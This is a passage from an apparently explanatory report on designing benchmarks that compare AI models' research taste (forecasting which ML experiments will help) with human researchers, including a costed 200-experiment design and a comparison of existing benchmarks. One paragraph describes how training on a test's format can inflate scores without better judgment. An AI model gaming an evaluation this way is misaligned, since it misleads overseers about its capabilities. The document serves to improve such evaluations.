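If a candidate the lab dislikes has a 10% chance of being run, its result counts ten times when it is run, to make up for similar candidates that weren't. The lab can spend most of its compute on the options it likes and still estimate how well the others would have done, although a few heavily weighted results make the estimate noisier.

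### Keeping out coding skill, memory and test preparation

A test of taste also has to separate choosing experiments from implementing them, or the best programmer may score highest. Yilin Huang called for this in the title of a 2026 position paper, *Why AI R&D Benchmarks Need to Measure Research Judgment Separately*. Jaffe and Sherburn cite the paper when they divide AI research into implementation and taste, and note that benchmarks covering the whole research process mix the two.

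To test whether a benchmark separates taste from coding, an evaluator can give the same ideas to two different implementers. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) did this with 66 ideas. The two AI models that wrote the code got results within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other on 58 ideas, including identical results on 25. Most of the large differences came from failed runs or from vague ideas, such as adding extra data without specifying which. Separating taste from coding therefore depends heavily on describing the ideas precisely.

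Implementers can also differ in how often they make mistakes. In Kanke's study, the AI auditors judged 18% of the experiments implemented by Opus 5.5 to be unsound, compared with 3% of those implemented by GPT-6.1 Sol. An evaluator should use the same implementer for everyone and check a sample of its code.

The AI must also make its choices before the results exist, because otherwise it may remember the results or find them online. A sealed, dated record of the choices is enough to prove when they were made. Kanke collected every forecast for a paper before running any of that paper's experiments, and used papers that were at most about two months old. Ren and colleagues used artificial datasets to prevent models from relying on memories of real ones.

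Even if the questions are new, an AI company can train a model on the format of a test. Ren and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula to 87 features of each question, such as the learning rate, using answers from the same question generator. The formula got 74.2% of the benchmark right, almost matching the best AI models' 76%. Giving GPT-4o, a much older model, a list of 20 learned rules raised its score nearly to that of Opus 5. A company could get a high score this way without improving its model's judgment anywhere else.

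An evaluator can detect this by comparing scores on the old questions with scores on new ones from a different source. A large gap means that the model has learned the test. Gains from practice on real experiments count as better taste if they carry over to new setups. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of how much a change to a training recipe would help. Records of experiments on four other model setups raised the average rank correlation between predictions and results from 0.63 to 0.73. The model had no records from the setup it was tested on, so this was a real improvement in taste.

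### A fair human comparison

A milestone defined by human ability needs a human reference group with the same information, time and incentives as the AI. Information may matter most. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 5 the records of 320 earlier experiments on a small language model, and its rank correlation on new experiments rose from 0.62 to 0.90. When they tested 13 models this way, the worst one with the records beat the best one without them. If an AI can read a lab's full experiment log and the researchers can't, the test may measure access to the log rather than research taste.

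The existing human baselines are weak. Wen and colleagues trained their system on past results but gave their experts no practice. They paid each expert $50 for completing a set of questions and mention no bonus for accuracy. Ren and colleagues recruited ten researchers, who averaged 51% on 50 questions. The best scored 66%, but with only 50 questions that score has a margin of error of about ±13 points, and the highest of ten scores is usually partly due to luck.

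An evaluator can test a human baseline by offering a random half of the researchers twice as much time or a bonus for accuracy. If that half scores higher than the other, the baseline was too low. Whether the researchers may use AI depends on the milestone. The AI Futures Project compares AI with the best human researchers working without any AI, so a baseline for that milestone should exclude AI help.

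### Enough tasks, at more than one scale

A benchmark needs many independent tasks because an AI's skill varies widely from task to task. Bansal and colleagues had models predict the results of 269 ideas on eight machine-learning tasks. GPT-6 Astra's predictions shared 81% of their variance with the actual results on one task and only 2% on another. An evaluator can check whether a benchmark has enough tasks by repeatedly drawing random sets of them and seeing whether the conclusion changes. TasteVal, which has eight tasks, would need about 107 to measure its best model's compute multiplier to within 20%.

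The rankings also have to hold when the scale changes. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. Some newer optimizers trained models with 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times faster than the standard one did, but were only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that other gains grow with scale.

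Better small experiments can reduce this problem. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared rankings of training datasets from small and large models. The rank correlation was below 0.75 with standard learning rates and above 0.92 when the small models trained with much lower ones. *DataDecide* compared measures of success and found that the probability a small model gives to the correct answer usually predicts which dataset will be best at large scale at least as well as accuracy does.

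The direct way to test whether small-scale results predict large-scale ones is to run a random sample of the candidates at large scale. *Signal and Noise* uses "decision accuracy" for the share of pairs that rank in the same order with small and large models. In the earlier normal model, a correlation of 0.8 between small-scale and large-scale gains would give a decision accuracy of about 80%.

The last requirement is evidence for forecasters that better scores lead to faster research. Foster and colleagues provide some evidence. With either of their selection systems, the AI agent needed about 15 hours to match what it had achieved in 24 hours with random choices, a speedup of about 1.6 times. However, their agent worked alone on benchmark tasks. A company could run a stronger test by randomly dividing its next research questions into two halves, letting the AI set the order of experiments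 for one half and its research leads for the other. If both groups had equal compute, the difference in time to a given improvement would show how much faster or slower research goes when the AI chooses.

### A design with 200 candidate experiments

Suppose an AI lab has 20 open questions about how to train its language models, such as which optimizer to use or how strictly to filter text. For each question, it collects ten candidate experiments, each a precise change to its standard training recipe. The lab removes only the candidates it can't run, because removing unpromising ones too would hide some of the skill it wants to measure, a problem called range restriction.

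The AI models and 25 researchers then forecast how much each of the 200 changes will help, at both small and large scale. Five of the researchers are leads who normally decide how the lab uses its compute. Both groups get the same descriptions and log of past experiments. The researchers have ten minutes per change and earn a bonus for accuracy. The lab seals all the forecasts before the first run.

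One coding agent then runs every candidate on a model with 100 million parameters, using three random seeds. Finally, the lab draws 40 candidates at random and runs them on a model ten times as large with ten times as much data, so each run takes about 100 times the compute. The lab also needs three runs of the standard recipe at this larger scale for comparison.

Wang and colleagues' 480 small runs took 8,572 H100-hours, or about 18 each. The table uses that figure and Jaffe and Sherburn's prices of $2.50 per H100-hour and $119 per hour of expert time.

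| Part of the design | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small runs (200 candidates, three seeds) | 10,700 H100-hours | $27,000 |
| Large runs (40 candidates and three of the standard recipe) | 76,800 H100-hours | $192,000 |
| Forecasts by 25 researchers | 833 hours | $99,000 |
| Total | | $318,000 |

The main score is ρ, the correlation between a forecaster's predictions and the measured gains. For the human baseline, the evaluator uses half the questions to pick the best of the five leads and measures that person's ρ on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This keeps lucky guesses from inflating the baseline.

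Suppose the AI's ρ is 0.60 and the best lead's is 0.45. If their forecasts correlate at 0.5, the sampling error in the difference is about 0.057 with 200 candidates. The AI's advantage will also vary between questions. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.2, then

error from the choice of questions = 0.2 / √20 ≈ 0.045

total error = √(0.057² + 0.045²) ≈ 0.073

The 95% margin is about ±0.14, so the interval for the AI's lead of 0.15 would barely exclude zero. An AI with a true lead of 0.15 would pass the test only a little over half the time. With a second queue of 200 candidates on 20 new questions, the margin would fall to ±0.10 and the AI would pass about 83% of the time. The two queues together would cost about $640,000.

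The evaluator could count the threshold as crossed if the combined results meet these conditions:

- On the small runs, the 95% interval for the AI's lead over the best research lead is entirely above zero.
- On the 80 large runs, the AI's estimated ρ is at least as high as the best lead's.
- The 95% interval for the correlation between small-scale and large-scale gains is entirely above 0.5. (If the lab measured a correlation of 0.8, the interval would be about 0.70 to 0.87.)

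This rule is strict, because an AI exactly as good as the best lead would almost always fail. It suits a company that wants to announce that its AI has surpassed its researchers. A company deciding whether to add safeguards should instead add them unless the results show that the AI is worse than the best lead.

The evaluator should also ask each forecaster to pick one candidate per question, then calculate the share of the possible gain those picks achieve. In the normal model, this share equals ρ on average. If the share is much lower than ρ, the forecaster is good at ranking ordinary ideas but misses the rare, very valuable ones.

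Once the lab has results for all 200 candidates, it can also test how well people and models learn from results. A researcher or AI picks one candidate, sees its stored result immediately and then picks the next. The lab can repeat this with many people and models without new training runs, as long as none of them has already seen the results. Wang and colleagues found that experience also helps over several rounds. In a search limited to 24 experiments, records of past work on the same model raised the best gain by 15.8%.

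This design still tests only choices from a fixed list. To also test the ability to think up better options, the lab could let each researcher and AI add their own candidates, then run those too.

### Which requirements existing benchmarks meet

The outcome-prediction column in the table refers to Wen and colleagues' test.

| Requirement | TASTE | TastyBench | Outcome prediction | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
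| Measured outcomes | No, expert preferences | Partly, citations | Yes | Yes |
| Outcomes for rejected options | No | Partly, only papers with at least 20 citations | Partly, only published methods | No |
| Separation from implementation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choices made before results exist | Yes, but nobody ran the proposals | No | Partly, one method postdates the model's knowledge | Yes |
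| Fair human reference group | Partly, the researchers had discussed the proposals | No | Partly, the experts had no practice | Mostly, same tools and budgets |
| Enough independent tasks | No, 92 overlapping pairs | No, 38 papers | Yes for models, no for people | No, eight tasks |
| Rankings survive a change of scale | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Resistance to training on the test | Partly, data only on request | No, public papers | Partly, new papers can replace old ones | Mostly, unpublished tasks |
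| Link to research speed | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

TasteVal comes closest to a valid benchmark overall, but nobody runs the experiments that its researchers reject, so its scores show how well a whole sequence of choices worked but not which choices were good. Wen and colleagues' test does evaluate individual choices. It compares two methods only when the same paper measured both, so differences in setup don't affect which one wins. However, it doesn't test how well a researcher uses one result to choose the next experiment.

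Kanke's study is rare in having both results for every option and forecasts made in advance. But it has no human baseline, and AI models judged how valuable each experiment was.

### What to do about problem selection

Nobody can run 200 research programs to see which was the best choice. AI companies' own records don't yet help much either. Kanke cites a May 2026 METR report that found no evidence of any of four leading companies relying on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

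Evaluators could start with choices that are broader than picking an experiment but still give results within weeks. Kanke's models chose their own questions, using a recent paper as inspiration. About 66% of their experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. Many of the ideas were predictable, with 44% matching lists of obvious follow-ups that AI models had written from the paper alone. Kanke suggests giving an agent and human researchers the same fixed research budget to divide among their own ideas and reallocate after the first results. This would test whether people and AI abandon weak directions early enough.

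Benchmarks based on published papers give results sooner, but they don't measure how well someone selects experiments. In IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues deliberately count weak papers as much as strong ones, because both show what a researcher chose to pursue. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* used citations to train a model that judges ideas, then used that judge to train another model that proposes them. The judge's skill carried over to later years and new fields, but citations still measure only how much attention papers got.

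Funding lotteries offer a better long-term test. AI models and human reviewers could both score every application before the draw and seal their scores. The winners would be a random sample of the applications in the draw, so their results would show who had forecast better. If every application entered the draw, the comparison would also avoid range restriction. Suppose the reviewers' scores correlate with outcomes at 0.3, the AI's at 0.2, and the two sets of scores with each other at 0.3. About 345 funded projects would give a 95% chance that the reviewers' scores showed the higher correlation. If the AI and the reviewers judged separate projects, each would need about 470. Stronger evidence that the reviewers were better would take more projects. About 1,000 would give an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, and a large funder could reach that number within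 a few rounds.

The AI models in the test would be obsolete by the time the projects finished. But the lottery would also show whether early signs, such as the results of a three-month pilot, predict how a project turns out five years later. If they do, evaluators could use those signs to test newer models' choice of problems within months.
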